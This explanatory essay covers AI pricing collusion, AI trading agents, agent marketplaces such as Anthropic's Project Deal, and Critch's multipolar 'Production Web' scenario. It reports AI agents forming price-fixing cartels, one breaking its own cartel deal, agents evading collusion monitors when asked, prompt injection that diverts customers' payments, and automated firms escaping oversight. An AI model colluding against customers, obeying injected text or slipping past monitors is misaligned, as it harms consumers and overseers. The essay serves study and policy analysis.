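Developers could instead run the probes themselves and give a regulator one score for each agent. That would be enough for the method that compares the top two scores with the rest, but Molinari and Bettineschi's detector needs the activations. Scores from different models would need a common scale. Even with a single model, when Mohsin and Rahman set a threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate on each of two tasks and then swapped the thresholds, the rates rose to 2.5% and 4%. Developers might also be reluctant to report their own customers.

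### What the results assume

Interpretability findings about one network, such as a feature, a circuit or a probe's accuracy, do not depend on how many other AIs exist. But anyone who concludes that an outcome will be good because no model contains a bad goal is relying on the one-decider assumption. In the examples of the port queue and the two pricing agents, the outcome is bad even though no model contains a bad goal.

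The one-principal assumption affects which goals researchers consider bad. An AI that negotiates for a haulage company may hide the lowest price its owner would accept. A deception probe might flag this, but the owner wants the AI to hide the price and the customer does not. Likewise, two sellers may both be pleased that their AIs coordinate. Researchers can find the AIs' plan, but they need a law or some other standard to decide whose interests count.

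Screening models for bad goals also keeps working only if the no-selection assumption holds. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models have a hidden bad goal, and a probe catches 90 of them without flagging any honest ones. Only 10 of the remaining 910 are bad. But if their goal helps them grow 10% a month faster than the others, and the probe keeps missing them, they will make up half the market after about 45 months. Detection may also get harder over time, because developers and customers will favour models that pass. When Mohsin and Rahman told agents about the monitoring and asked colluders to evade it, the share of attempts caught fell from 87% to 55%, even though those agents had no training in evasion.

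## Do pricing algorithms learn to collude?

The two haulage AIs kept charging 10 because each correctly forecast that its rival would match a price cut. Real pricing software would have to learn to predict this, either from experience or in earlier training. Economists have studied simulated markets and petrol stations to test whether it does.

### Why high prices can last

Suppose n sellers offer the same product and customers buy from the cheapest. If every seller charges the monopoly price, each earns π/n per period, where π is the monopoly profit. A seller that charges slightly less takes almost all of π, but only for one period. The others then cut their prices to cost permanently, and nobody makes a profit after that.

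Let δ be the discount factor that the sellers apply to the next period's profit. Keeping to the high price is worth

π/n + δπ/n + δ²π/n + … = (π/n) / (1 − δ).

Undercutting is worth π. The high price can therefore last if (π/n) / (1 − δ) is at least π, which means

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

Two sellers need a discount factor of at least 0.5 to sustain collusion, and ten need at least 0.9. With more sellers, each one has a smaller share to lose by cheating and gains more from taking the whole market.

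The calculation assumes that rivals react in the next period. If they take k periods to notice, the cheat earns π in each of them, and the condition becomes δ^k ≥ 1 − 1/n. Ten sellers with a monthly discount factor of 0.99 can keep the price high only if they notice a cut within ten months. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023) points out that software that checks rivals' prices every few minutes makes cheating much less attractive.

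But the theory only identifies prices that can last. Selling at cost is an equilibrium too, because a seller that raises its price alone loses all its customers. To predict which price a market will reach, we need to know how the sellers learn.

### Learning by trial and error

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, studied a simple method called Q-learning. The algorithm keeps a table with a score for every price it could charge in every situation. In their main experiment, two sellers chose among 15 prices and remembered only the last pair of prices, so each table had 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 scores. After each period, the algorithm updates one of them:

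new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit + δ × best score in the next situation).

With α = 0.15 and δ = 0.95, if a price with a score of 6.00 earns 0.30 and leads to a situation whose best score is 6.20, its new score is 6.03. The algorithm usually charges the highest-scoring price, but it also tries random prices, often at first and less over time.

The two products were similar but not identical, so a cheaper seller gained many customers but not all. Each unit cost 1 to make. The competitive price, meaning the Nash equilibrium when sellers meet only once, was about 1.47, and a monopolist owning both firms would have charged about 1.92. The algorithms started with none of this information and could not communicate. On average they ended up earning 85% of the extra profit that perfect collusion would have brought. The figure was 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

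Calvano and colleagues then forced one algorithm to cut its price for a single period. The other cut its price in response, and the two usually returned to their old prices within five to seven periods. For example, the rival's price dropped from 1.78 to about 1.54, whatever the size of the original cut. The algorithm that was forced to cut its price ended up worse off in more than 95% of cases.

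### Two doubts about the simulations

The first doubt is that the algorithms learn slowly. With typical settings, they needed about 850,000 periods to settle, which would take eight years for a shop that changed its prices every five minutes. The shop would lose money on random prices for much of that time.

Calvano and colleagues reply that profits start to rise long before the algorithms settle, and that firms could train their software in simulations first. They tested the second idea by giving trained algorithms new partners. The share of the collusive gain they earned fell from 85% to about 20%, so most of what the algorithms had learned worked only with the old partner. The share then recovered to somewhat below its old level in less than a tenth of the original training time.

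High prices may also result from a mistake rather than collusion. An algorithm that tried a price cut only twice, both times in a bad week, may never learn that price cuts can raise profit. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) cites work by Abada and Lambin and by den Boer and colleagues in which too little experimentation produced prices that only looked collusive. Customers pay the same either way, but a mistake is less likely to last because a firm with better software could profit by undercutting.

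The punishments are good evidence that the algorithms in the 2020 study were not just making mistakes. In about half the runs, neither algorithm could have done better against the other's strategy. Algorithms with no memory, which cannot punish, earned little more than competitive profits. When Calvano and colleagues lowered the discount factor from 0.95 to 0.35, the profit gain fell from 85% to 16%, roughly as theory predicts.

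Other learning methods behave differently. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, paired seven standard methods, not including Q-learning, in a market for identical goods. One of the seven, UCB, favours options it has seldom tried and kept prices near the ceiling when it played against itself. Of the 21 pairings without UCB, 20 ended at competitive prices. The Q-learning results show that software can learn to collude, but not that most pricing software does.

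### German petrol stations

Software that set prices by machine learning became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. German law requires stations to report their prices, so Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) could study the software's effects in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. Because they did not know which stations had bought the software, they looked for abrupt changes in behaviour, such as more price changes per day or faster reactions to rivals. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two such changes came within four weeks, which was true of about a fifth of stations.

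Stations that adopted the software might differ from other stations in ways that also affect profits. For instance, a manager who expects a new housing estate nearby may buy the software and also raise prices for reasons unrelated to it. Assad and colleagues therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, since a brand's support for the software has little to do with conditions at one station.

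Clark and Ershov report that adopting pricing software raised fuel stations' margins by about 15%. Stations with no local competitor saw no increase. If the software had helped mainly by forecasting demand, those stations should have gained too. In places with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted the software, and were then almost 40% higher than where none had. The price at the pump rises by much less. If a station earns 8 cents on a litre that sells for 1.40 euros, a 40% higher margin adds 3.2 cents, or about 2%, to the price.

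Where every station had adopted algorithmic pricing, they also became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to match an increase. This resembles the punishment in the simulations. The study is the best evidence that the problem exists outside the laboratory, although it inferred adoption from behaviour and could not determine whether neighbouring stations used the same product. Harrington (2024) notes that many German stations used software from one company, a2i Systems.

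### When rivals share the software

If one company sets prices for several rivals, its software may not need to learn to punish price cuts. A supplier that priced for both haulage companies could calculate which price would earn them the most together. This would be a small version of the bloc that AIs might form by merging, except that the owners would still nominally compete.

American tenants have accused RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, of coordinating rents in roughly this way. Clark and Ershov counted more than 20 lawsuits against it in 2022 and 2023. The plaintiffs argued that landlords gave RealPage private data on their flats and received recommendations based partly on competitors' data. The US Department of Justice sued in 2024 and proposed a settlement in November 2025. RealPage would stop using rivals' current private data to recommend rents, and any private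 data it used to train its models would have to be at least a year old.

Higher rents alone would not prove collusion. Software that detects rising demand sooner will raise rents sooner, and it should also lower them sooner when flats stand empty. Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim (2024) found signs of both this useful responsiveness and harm to competition.

### Language models need no training period

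A language model can start pricing at once, so the objection about time does not apply to it. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices for both firms in the market that Calvano and colleagues had used. Each agent received the last 100 periods of prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself. It was not told that its competitor was an AI.

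Fish and colleagues instructed both agents to maximise long-run profit and tested two additions to that instruction. The first told the agents to avoid actions that "undermine profitability", and the second reminded them that a lower price usually sells more. After only 300 periods, prices were well above the competitive level with either wording. They were substantially higher with the first, and profits came close to a monopolist's. When the researchers asked, agents given the first wording also answered that lower prices sell more, so the reminder in the second wording did not add new information.

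Agents with the first wording wrote more often about avoiding price wars. To test whether this writing affected prices, Fish and colleagues went back to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence warning against a price war. The agent then set its next price higher by about 5% of the monopoly markup. A sentence recommending undercutting lowered the price by about the same amount.

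Telling the agents to prefer profit sooner over profit later should have made collusion harder, but average prices hardly changed (1.685 compared with 1.689), and the agents wrote about price wars more often. A language model may therefore not respond to a lower discount factor as the formula predicts.

A merchant may not know this is happening. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether its pricing advice would lead to collusion, the answer was no.

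### Tests on newer models

In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the wording that had produced the highest prices. Average profit was 43% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. The more capable model still overcharged customers, but by less than GPT-4 had.

Later in the year, Lee ran four-firm markets using a cheap model from each of four developers, with reasoning set as low as each model allowed. The table shows the share of the possible collusive gain that the firms achieved when all four used the same model, and how the models ranked by profit when they competed with one another.

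| Model | Gain when all four firms use it | Profit rank in mixed markets |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79% | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 72% | 3 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 24% | 1 |
| GPT-5 nano | none | 4 |

GPT-5 nano was not competing hard. Its prices drifted above even the monopoly level, so customers paid more and the firms still gained nothing.

Mixing models did not reliably reduce collusion. Markets with Gemini were more collusive than their members' single-model markets would suggest, because Gemini opened with the highest price and the others settled a little below it. Once prices had settled, Gemini responded to only about one in five new undercuts. High prices in these markets therefore depended less on punishment than the theory assumes. They also depended on the firm using Gemini, which was losing profit to the firms that priced below it. If owners noticed and switched from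 Gemini to the more profitable DeepSeek, selection could push the market towards the 24% of an all-DeepSeek market.

The way a firm connects a model to the market can matter as much as which model it chooses. Bichler and colleagues had some agents set a price every period after reading the full record, including the rival's prices. Two such agents competing with each other kept prices high even when the goods were identical. Two agents that saw only summaries of their own profits and updated their pricing every 25 or 50 periods moved towards competitive prices. An auditor who checked only the model and its instructions would miss this difference.

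Breaking up a collusive pair may not help customers. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) describes a pilot with GPT-6-Luna in which three of five two-firm markets settled into collusion within 23 periods. When the researchers replaced one firm's agent with a fresh one, prices rose because the newcomers opened above the monopoly price. Prices stayed in the collusive range for only 9 of the next 30 periods.

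In all these experiments, agents could communicate only through prices. When models can write to each other, some explicitly agree to fix prices. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, by the testing company Andon Labs, reports that Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's business simulations. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a later test in which three models ran competing vending machines and could email one another under pseudonyms. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it, as cartel theory would predict for a seller that thinks it can get away with undercutting the others.

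### AI traders

Speculators in financial markets can collude by trading too cautiously. Suppose several of them know that a share is worth more than its price. If each buys a little, the price stays low for longer and they all profit, but if one buys heavily, the price jumps and reveals what they know.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated such speculators with Q-learning. The speculators earned profits above the competitive level in a wide range of conditions, for two reasons. One of the two reasons applied when there was little random trading and prices responded weakly to information. The algorithms then learned to react to the price, and a large unexpected move set off a period of aggressive trading that cut everyone's profits, much like the price wars between sellers.

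When random trading was heavy, the algorithms couldn't distinguish a rival's cheating from noise, so they didn't learn to punish it. Instead, a learning error made them trade cautiously. For example, if aggressive trading earns 10 half the time and loses 6 half the time, while cautious trading always earns 1, aggressive trading earns more on average (2 versus 1). But an algorithm that evaluates a strategy only by its latest result will drop aggressive trading after the first loss and, if it has stopped experimenting, never try it again. It has a 1 in 32 chance of still trading aggressively after five rounds. The real algorithms use more than one result, but they have the same bias against strategies with volatile profits. If all the speculators have this bias, they all earn more than they would in competition.

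The two mechanisms call for different remedies because less random trading strengthens the first kind of collusion and weakens the second. Both kinds make prices less accurate and trading more expensive for other investors. All the speculators in the simulations used identical algorithms, which Dou and colleagues consider helpful to collusion but not essential.

Brown (2025) objected to the word "collusion" in a Bloomberg column, *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, arguing that collusion means a secret agreement and that the paper itself says there was no agreement, communication or intent. This is a fair point about blame, but investors on the other side of the trades lose money whether or not the behavior is called collusion. The second mechanism would also not qualify under the stricter definition that Calvano and colleagues use, which requires punishment.

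Automated traders can also do damage that none of them profits from. The official investigation of the crash of 6 May 2010 found that, in one 14-second period, fast-trading programs traded more than 27,000 futures contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Many programs in the stock market then stopped trading because prices had moved too far, a sensible precaution for each firm. With so few buyers and sellers left, some shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000. Exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades. A pause in trading helped end the crash, but a pause would not correct a price that stays slightly too high for years.

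### What the law forbids

Two haulage owners who agree by telephone to charge 10 break the law almost everywhere, but they usually break no law if each leaves the price at 10 because it sees that the other will match a cut. American law prohibits agreements that restrain trade, and European law also covers looser forms of deliberate coordination. Neither generally bans a firm from responding intelligently to its rivals' prices. Clark and Ershov conclude that independently adopting pricing software would be legal in most jurisdictions, even if prices rose as a result.

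Firms that agree to fix prices cannot use software as a defence. Bostoen, in *Artificial Intelligence and Competition Law*, mentions a case in which Amazon sellers used software to carry out an ordinary cartel agreement on the prices of celebrity posters. The case led to enforcement in both the United States and Britain. The cartels that Claude Fable 5 formed in simulation would raise a harder question, because the agents agreed but their owners might not know. Daniel Glad, a senior official at the US Department of Justice, said in 2026 that "'the model did it' is not compliance", as Fish and colleagues report.

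Pricing software is easier to test than a manager's thinking. Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities obtain a firm's algorithm, run it in a simulation of its market, and cut a rival's price to see whether the algorithm retaliates. But matching a rival's lower price can also be ordinary competition, so a ban on all retaliation would stop firms from competing in this way. Germany's Monopolies Commission, which advises the government, suggested in 2018 that if evidence of algorithmic collusion emerged, firms caught breaking competition law might have to prove that their software had not contributed.

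Lee's results make it harder to decide whom to punish. The firm using Gemini raised prices first and earned less than the firms using Claude or DeepSeek, which followed. A penalty for raising prices first would miss the firms that gained most. Broadening the legal definition of an agreement could also hinder safety agreements between AI companies, since the same laws can apply to them.

### Faithful agents and higher prices

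When two intent-aligned AIs hold the price of a delivery at 10, each does what its owner wants, and customers pay more than they would if the AIs competed on price. Intent alignment rules out some collusion, because an AI that forms a cartel has failed an owner who wants to obey the law, but it does not rule out high prices that the law allows.

Better alignment could raise prices. Suppose the two haulage companies set prices once a year and have a discount factor of 0.95. A human manager who has a 60% chance of leaving before next year, and cares only about profit earned while in the job, gives next year's profit a weight of 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.38. That is below the 0.5 that two sellers need to sustain a high price, so the manager undercuts the rival and customers benefit. An AI aligned with the owner gives next year's profit the owner's weight of 0.95 and keeps the price high. Similarly, Anthropic's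 shopkeeping model benefited customers at its principal's expense when it gave discounts to those who pushed for them.

The experiments support this only in part. Q-learning algorithms colluded more when they were more patient, and GPT-4 charged more when its instructions emphasised profit. But telling language models to discount the future made no difference, and GPT-5.2 colluded less than GPT-4 had with the same instructions. GPT-5 nano's prices were too high even for a monopolist, so an AI that served its owner better would have charged customers less. Serving owners more faithfully raises prices only when the agents would otherwise have charged less than the most profitable price.

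An AI that cared about customers as well as its owner would behave differently. If one haulage AI cut its price from 10 to 9 and the other matched it, each company would lose 50 a day and the hundred customers would save a total of 100. An AI that valued customers' savings more than half as much as the same amount of profit for its owner would therefore cut the price. Its owner would soon notice the loss and could replace it with an AI that cared less about customers.

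## What happens when AI agents trade for people?

The customers who paid 10 for a delivery had no AI of their own. An agent working for one of them could ask every haulage company in the region for a price, read the small print and switch to a cheaper firm the same afternoon. AIs would then be on both sides of the market, often acting for people who never see the negotiation.

### What economists expect

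Many worthwhile trades never happen because they are too much trouble to arrange. If a woman would sell her old bicycle for anything above 20 and a neighbour would pay up to 50, a sale would leave them 30 better off in total. But if the advert, the messages and the haggling take time they value at 35, the sale isn't worth making. It would be worthwhile if two agents did that work for 1.

Economists call such obstacles transaction costs. In 1937 Ronald Coase used them to explain why firms exist. An employer can give an employee the next task without finding a supplier and agreeing on a price each time. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Coasean Singularity?* that AI agents could cut these costs dramatically. They expect people to weigh the effort an agent saves against the quality of its decisions. Someone whose agent pays 5 too much for a bicycle but saves an hour of searching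 may be content.

They also expect firms to compete to design agents and make money from them. This could weaken the assumption that an agent serves one principal. If a shopping agent is free because sellers pay its developer for each referral, the buyer and the developer will want different things from it.

In *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh ask what institutions such markets would need. When a human broker cheats a client, the client can find the broker, sue and warn other people. An AI agent that someone runs briefly and then deletes has no address, assets or reputation to lose.

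### A market in an office

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes how, for a week in December 2025, 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office let AI agents buy and sell real belongings for them, with a budget of $100 each. Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to trade, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the office messaging system without consulting anyone.

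Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each person's agent had an even chance of running on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. One of the all-Opus markets was real, and employees learned which one only after they had answered a survey about all four. The agents in that market made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Asked about paying for such a service, 46% of participants said they would.

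The experiment had no market in which employees haggled for themselves, so it doesn't show whether the agents did better than people would have. The participants volunteered, worked for an AI company, and knew they would meet their trading partners to hand over the goods. Anthropic supplied the budget and all the agents, and did not make the market especially competitive. The results are good evidence that agents can complete ordinary sales among friendly colleagues, but they provide little evidence about how agents would deal with strangers or with businesses that profit from misleading them.

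### Misjudged wishes

When one participant collected his purchases, he found that his agent had bought him the same model of snowboard he already owned. The agent had correctly guessed his taste from a short interview but did not know what he already had.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) measured how well agents understand the people they work for. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, chatted with Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read, and sent an agent to trade for a better one. Each person also ranked ten books. The agents ordered 61% of the possible pairs of these books the same way their person did, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation. The agents traded well, and the market fell short mostly because the agents lacked information about the people they represented.

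Better bargaining can make this kind of mistake more harmful. A reader might get 10 units of value from the thriller she has brought and 4 from a travel book, while her agent believes the opposite. She loses 1.8 units on average if the agent is clumsy and manages to swap the thriller for the travel book 30% of the time, but 5.4 if it is skilled and manages the swap 90% of the time.

Both agents are intent-aligned, so making them more loyal would not help the reader. The reader would benefit from an agent that recognizes how little it knows and asks, as the uncertain AI in the off-switch game does. The agents in Project Deal could not ask, because they had no way to go back to their owners.

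Asking also uses effort the agent is supposed to save. If a question takes time the reader values at 0.5 and has a 20% chance of preventing a loss of 6, its expected benefit is 1.2 and the agent should ask. If the chance is 5%, the expected benefit is 0.3 and the agent should not ask. Even a perfectly faithful agent will therefore occasionally buy the wrong thing.

When that happens, somebody has to bear the loss. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every American state has adopted, already lets two programs form a binding contract without any person reviewing it. Anthropic therefore slightly overstates the gap when it writes that policy and legal frameworks for AI models that transact for people don't exist yet. But a rule that makes the snowboard sale binding does not settle whether the owner, the agent's developer or the seller should pay for the mistake.

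### Unequal agents

Many items sold in more than one of Anthropic's four markets, so the company could compare the prices different agents got for the same item. On average, a seller with Opus earned $2.68 more than a seller with Haiku, and a buyer with Opus paid $2.45 less. These differences are large because the median price was $12. A broken folding bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and for $38 when Haiku did. Opus users also completed about two more deals each. Anthropic cautions that the price estimates may be too high if Opus was also better at finding good opportunities.

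Participants rated the fairness of each deal on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Deals made by Opus agents averaged 4.05, and those made by Haiku agents averaged 4.06. Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents did not notice their disadvantage.

The evidence for that conclusion is weak. In the two mixed markets, 28 people had Opus once and Haiku once, and 17 preferred the results Opus got them while 11 preferred Haiku's. At least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the result to be statistically significant, so the survey could easily have missed a real preference. But participants saw four sets of results side by side. A customer in an ordinary market would see only one, and would have no way of knowing that another agent could have sold the bicycle for $65.

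More faithful agents would not close the gap, because Haiku was not disloyal to anyone. Giving everyone a better model would close it, but might leave everyone worse off. Suppose the stronger model costs 2 more per deal. By Anthropic's estimates, a seller who pays for it gains 0.68 after that cost and a buyer gains 0.45, whichever model the other side uses. If both pay, their advantages nearly cancel and the price rises by only 0.23, so the seller ends up 1.77 worse off and the buyer 2.23 worse off than if both had used the weaker model.

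This calculation leaves out the extra deals that Opus users made. Upgrading benefits everybody if stronger agents find trades that weaker ones would miss, but not if they merely get to the same trades first. Comparing people within one market cannot distinguish these cases.

Instructions made less difference than the choice of model. Sellers who told their agents to bargain aggressively received about $6 more for what they sold, but they had also asked for about $26 more. Once Anthropic took this into account, neither aggressive sellers nor aggressive buyers did significantly better. In Project Swap, where Anthropic re-ran each trading floor dozens of times, the model again mattered more than the instructions.

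Other negotiations suggest that manner does matter. MIT Sloan's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* reports that warmer agents got better outcomes against other AIs in an international competition where people wrote the agents' instructions. A Yale study compared five leading models in 15,000 simulated negotiations, but Yale's announcement named neither the models nor the winner, according to Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026).

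### First offers and false claims

In a larger market, an agent also has to choose whom to deal with. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, simulated this at Microsoft with up to 100 customers' agents and 300 businesses' agents. Customers wanted, for example, particular Mexican dishes and a restaurant with outdoor seating. A customer's gain from an order was

value × fit − price,

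where fit was 1 if the order met every requirement and 0 otherwise. The researchers set the value at twice the average price of the items. Someone who wanted a meal that usually costs 20 would therefore gain 20 from a suitable one at that price and lose 20 on an unsuitable one.

When the researchers gave each agent the three best matches, some models came close to the best possible result for customers. Agents that had to search for themselves did worse. Increasing the number of search results from 3 to 100 reduced customers' total gains by 4% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they could see.

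All the models tended to accept the first offer they received. Depending on the model and the type of business, they chose it between 60% and 100% of the time. The rate was lowest for GPT-4.1 with contractors, where it chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13% of the time.

Taking the first offer costs a customer nothing if later offers are no better. But if three restaurants' prices are independent and spread evenly between 8 and 12, the first offer will cost 10 on average and the cheapest 9. The effect on the restaurants could be worse. If every agent takes the first offer, a restaurant that cuts its price by 2 but replies second will sell nothing, so owners will spend on faster replies instead of lower prices or better food. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) warns more generally that quirks that are harmless in single agents might compound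 into unwanted outcomes for everyone.

A developer can fix this failure one agent at a time. An agent that waits for three offers gets its own customer a better price, so customers have a reason to use one. If enough of them do, restaurants will have to compete on price again.

Bansal and colleagues also tested how easily businesses could manipulate customers' agents. To some businesses' descriptions they added fake awards, fake reviews or warnings about food poisoning at other restaurants. To others they added prompt injection, text that poses as an instruction to the AI reading it, such as an order to choose this restaurant over all others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of the tactics, although the stronger prompt injection had some success with Gemini. Prompt injection often diverted every payment from GPT-4o and from two small open-weight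 models, which also fell for some of the ordinary sales tricks.

These are models from 2025, and newer ones may resist the same text. But the businesses in the simulation did not learn from their results, as real ones would. A dishonest restaurant could try a thousand wordings and keep whichever brought in orders. If each had a 1 in 500 chance of fooling a given model, the restaurant would find at least one that worked with probability

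1 − (499/500)^1000 ≈ 86%.

The same wording might then work on every agent built on that model.

Customers would benefit from agents that ignored strangers' instructions and checked claims about awards. This takes both skill and alignment, since an agent that takes orders from a restaurant has stopped working for its customer. But if a restaurant's owner wants invented reviews, the owner's intent-aligned agent will write them. Diners would need that agent to refuse to lie even for its owner, who might then switch to an agent that would lie.

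### When every limit is known

Accurate information can also prevent trade. A buyer's agent needs to know that its owner hopes to pay 500 but would pay up to 1,000. If the seller's agent learns this too, it will ask for close to 1,000. Information can leave someone worse off in a negotiation because it changes what the other side does. The statistician David Blackwell showed that a person deciding alone can never lose by receiving more information, because they can always ignore it.

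*Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in several kinds of trade. In one, a double auction, three buyers and three sellers each named a single price at the same time and could not revise it. The highest bid was matched with the lowest asking price, the second highest with the second lowest, and so on. A matched pair traded at the midpoint of their prices if the bid was at least as high as the asking price, and trading stopped at the first pair whose bid was lower.

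In one version, agents knew how buyers ranked by how much they valued the goods and how sellers ranked by cost. In another, they knew everyone's exact values and costs. The table shows the share of the possible gains from trade that five of the models achieved.

| Model running all six agents | Agents know the order | Agents know exact values and costs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
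| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |

For example, suppose a buyer values a machine at 90 and a seller's cost is 30. If they know only the order of these figures, the buyer might bid 80 and the seller might ask 40, so they trade at 60. Once each knows the other's exact figure, the buyer bids 45 and the seller asks 75. Either price would leave both sides better off, but the bid is below the ask, so they do not trade and lose the gain of 60 they could have shared. In the experiment, exact information led sellers to ask for more with all ten models and buyers to bid less with nine. The rules still matched the right buyers with the right sellers, but many of those pairs did not trade because their bids were below the asks.

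Each agent in the machine example tries to get its owner a good price. The buyer would have done better to bid 75, but it could not know that the seller would ask for 75. Any price from 30 to 90 is a Nash equilibrium if both sides name it, so the difficulty is choosing the same one. Training one agent to be more generous would get its owner more trades, but on worse terms.

Changes to the rules can help both sides. Erdogan and colleagues also had a buyer and a seller bargain over one item by exchanging messages. They scored each agreement by

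4(v − p)(p − c) / (v − c)²,

where v is the buyer's value, c is the seller's cost and p is the price. An equal split scores 1, a 90–10 split scores 0.36, and failure to agree scores 0. With only two messages, one side made an offer and the other could only take it or leave it. Exact information then gave whoever went first nearly everything. GPT-5.1 sellers received 97% of the gain when they made the offer and 0.4% when they answered one. When the agents could exchange six messages, exact information raised the average score for seven of the ten models, although Grok 4.7's fell from 0.71 to 0.17.

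Detailed information also helped when trades were complicated. When agents bartered ten kinds of goods instead of two, nine of the ten models did better with the other side's exact values than with only a ranking of what it wanted. In another test, a mediator given both sides' exact values proposed exchanges close to the best possible. A market could therefore let agents tell a mediator what they would conceal from each other. The agents' owners would have to trust the mediator, and agents could still gain by misreporting their values, as raters can when they train a shared model.

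### A town where wages stood still

The auction agents reacted too strongly to what they learned, but the agents in *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) hardly reacted at all. The study placed 100 agents in a simulation of Lakeside, a tourist district of Pokhara in Nepal. The agents worked shifts and shopped, and some owned businesses whose prices and wages they could set.

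The researchers compared two-week simulated runs in which a tourist arrived every two hours on average with runs in which six arrived every hour. With more tourists, about 50% more businesses made sales and each took in about three times as much, so total revenue was 4.62 times as high. In a human town, we would expect busy restaurants to raise their prices and offer more pay to attract staff. In the simulation, agents changed the prices of about 0.3% of menu items in both conditions. Total wages were only 3% higher with more tourists, which could easily be chance, so wages fell from 90% of revenue to 20%.

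People don't change prices every day either. Mark Bils and Peter Klenow (2004) found that a typical American consumer price lasted a little over four months. At that rate, roughly one price in ten would change within two weeks, so prices in the simulated town were still unusually rigid.

Money that went directly to households also stopped moving. Regmi and colleagues gave 5,000 rupees each to 20 agents chosen at random, and 13 simulated days later these agents still held 96.7% of it. People typically spend between 20% and 50% of a windfall. If everyone who receives money spends a fraction m of it with someone else, who does the same, a gift of 1 eventually creates a total income of

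1 / (1 − m).

This is 1.54 if m is 0.35, but only 1.04 if m is 0.04, which is about what these agents spent.

Part of the rigidity came from the simulation. Regmi and colleagues acknowledge that menu prices were sticky by design, and agents used the price-setting tool only about 18 times per run, out of some 28,000 actions. The researchers did not test whether reminding owners that they could raise wages would have changed anything. Replacing the model behind the agents significantly altered every outcome they compared, including inequality and median wealth. The frozen wages may therefore be specific to this model and simulated town.

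Agents that served their owners better would fix some of this. A manager's agent would notice full tables and raise prices, and a worker's agent would ask for more pay or apply to the restaurant next door. But no agent in the town had the job of making wages keep up with revenue. When wages do keep up in a human economy, it is because employers fear losing staff. That depends on how workers and rival employers respond, as well as on any one agent's loyalty.

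A failure of the whole market can also test the alignment of the agents in it. *Claude Coke* (Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues, 2026) simulated an economy of small businesses in which ordinary coordination failures could cause losses, and many of the firms went bankrupt. Pressure to recover the money could change which tools an agent chose, and the tools that offered a way to recover it were often harmful. Refusing to break the law would not have saved an agent's firm from bankruptcy, but it would have kept the losses from leading to crimes against other people.

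## Can every AI be aligned and the outcome still be bad?

People can recover from bankrupt firms and overpriced deliveries. Since 2021, researchers have argued over whether competition among AIs could permanently harm humanity even if every AI were intent-aligned. The argument began with a forum post by the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch, and Paul Christiano and others replied at length.

### Processes that outlast their participants

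Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes*, describes a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one of them stops at a shop window, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people lead at different times, but the group still arrives. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process because it recovers from disturbances and depends little on which person does which job. Someone who wants to keep one friend away from the restaurant may find it easier to persuade the whole group than to persuade only that friend. Critch thinks AI could be similar, and that aligning or shutting down one system might be harder, and achieve less, than changing the conditions that all of them face.

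The main example is a story called the Production Web. Rival software companies sell assistants that can do most of a manager's job, and firms that don't use them fall behind. Automated companies in construction, property, materials and utilities start trading with one another, until they can make almost anything without outside help. They switch to digital currencies because banks are too slow, which leaves regulators without a paper trail. Since people receive plenty of cheap goods, nobody can prove harm in court. Even the companies' boards can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely keeping them content. By the time people are sure something is wrong, they depend on the companies too much to stop them. The companies gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and humanity dies out.

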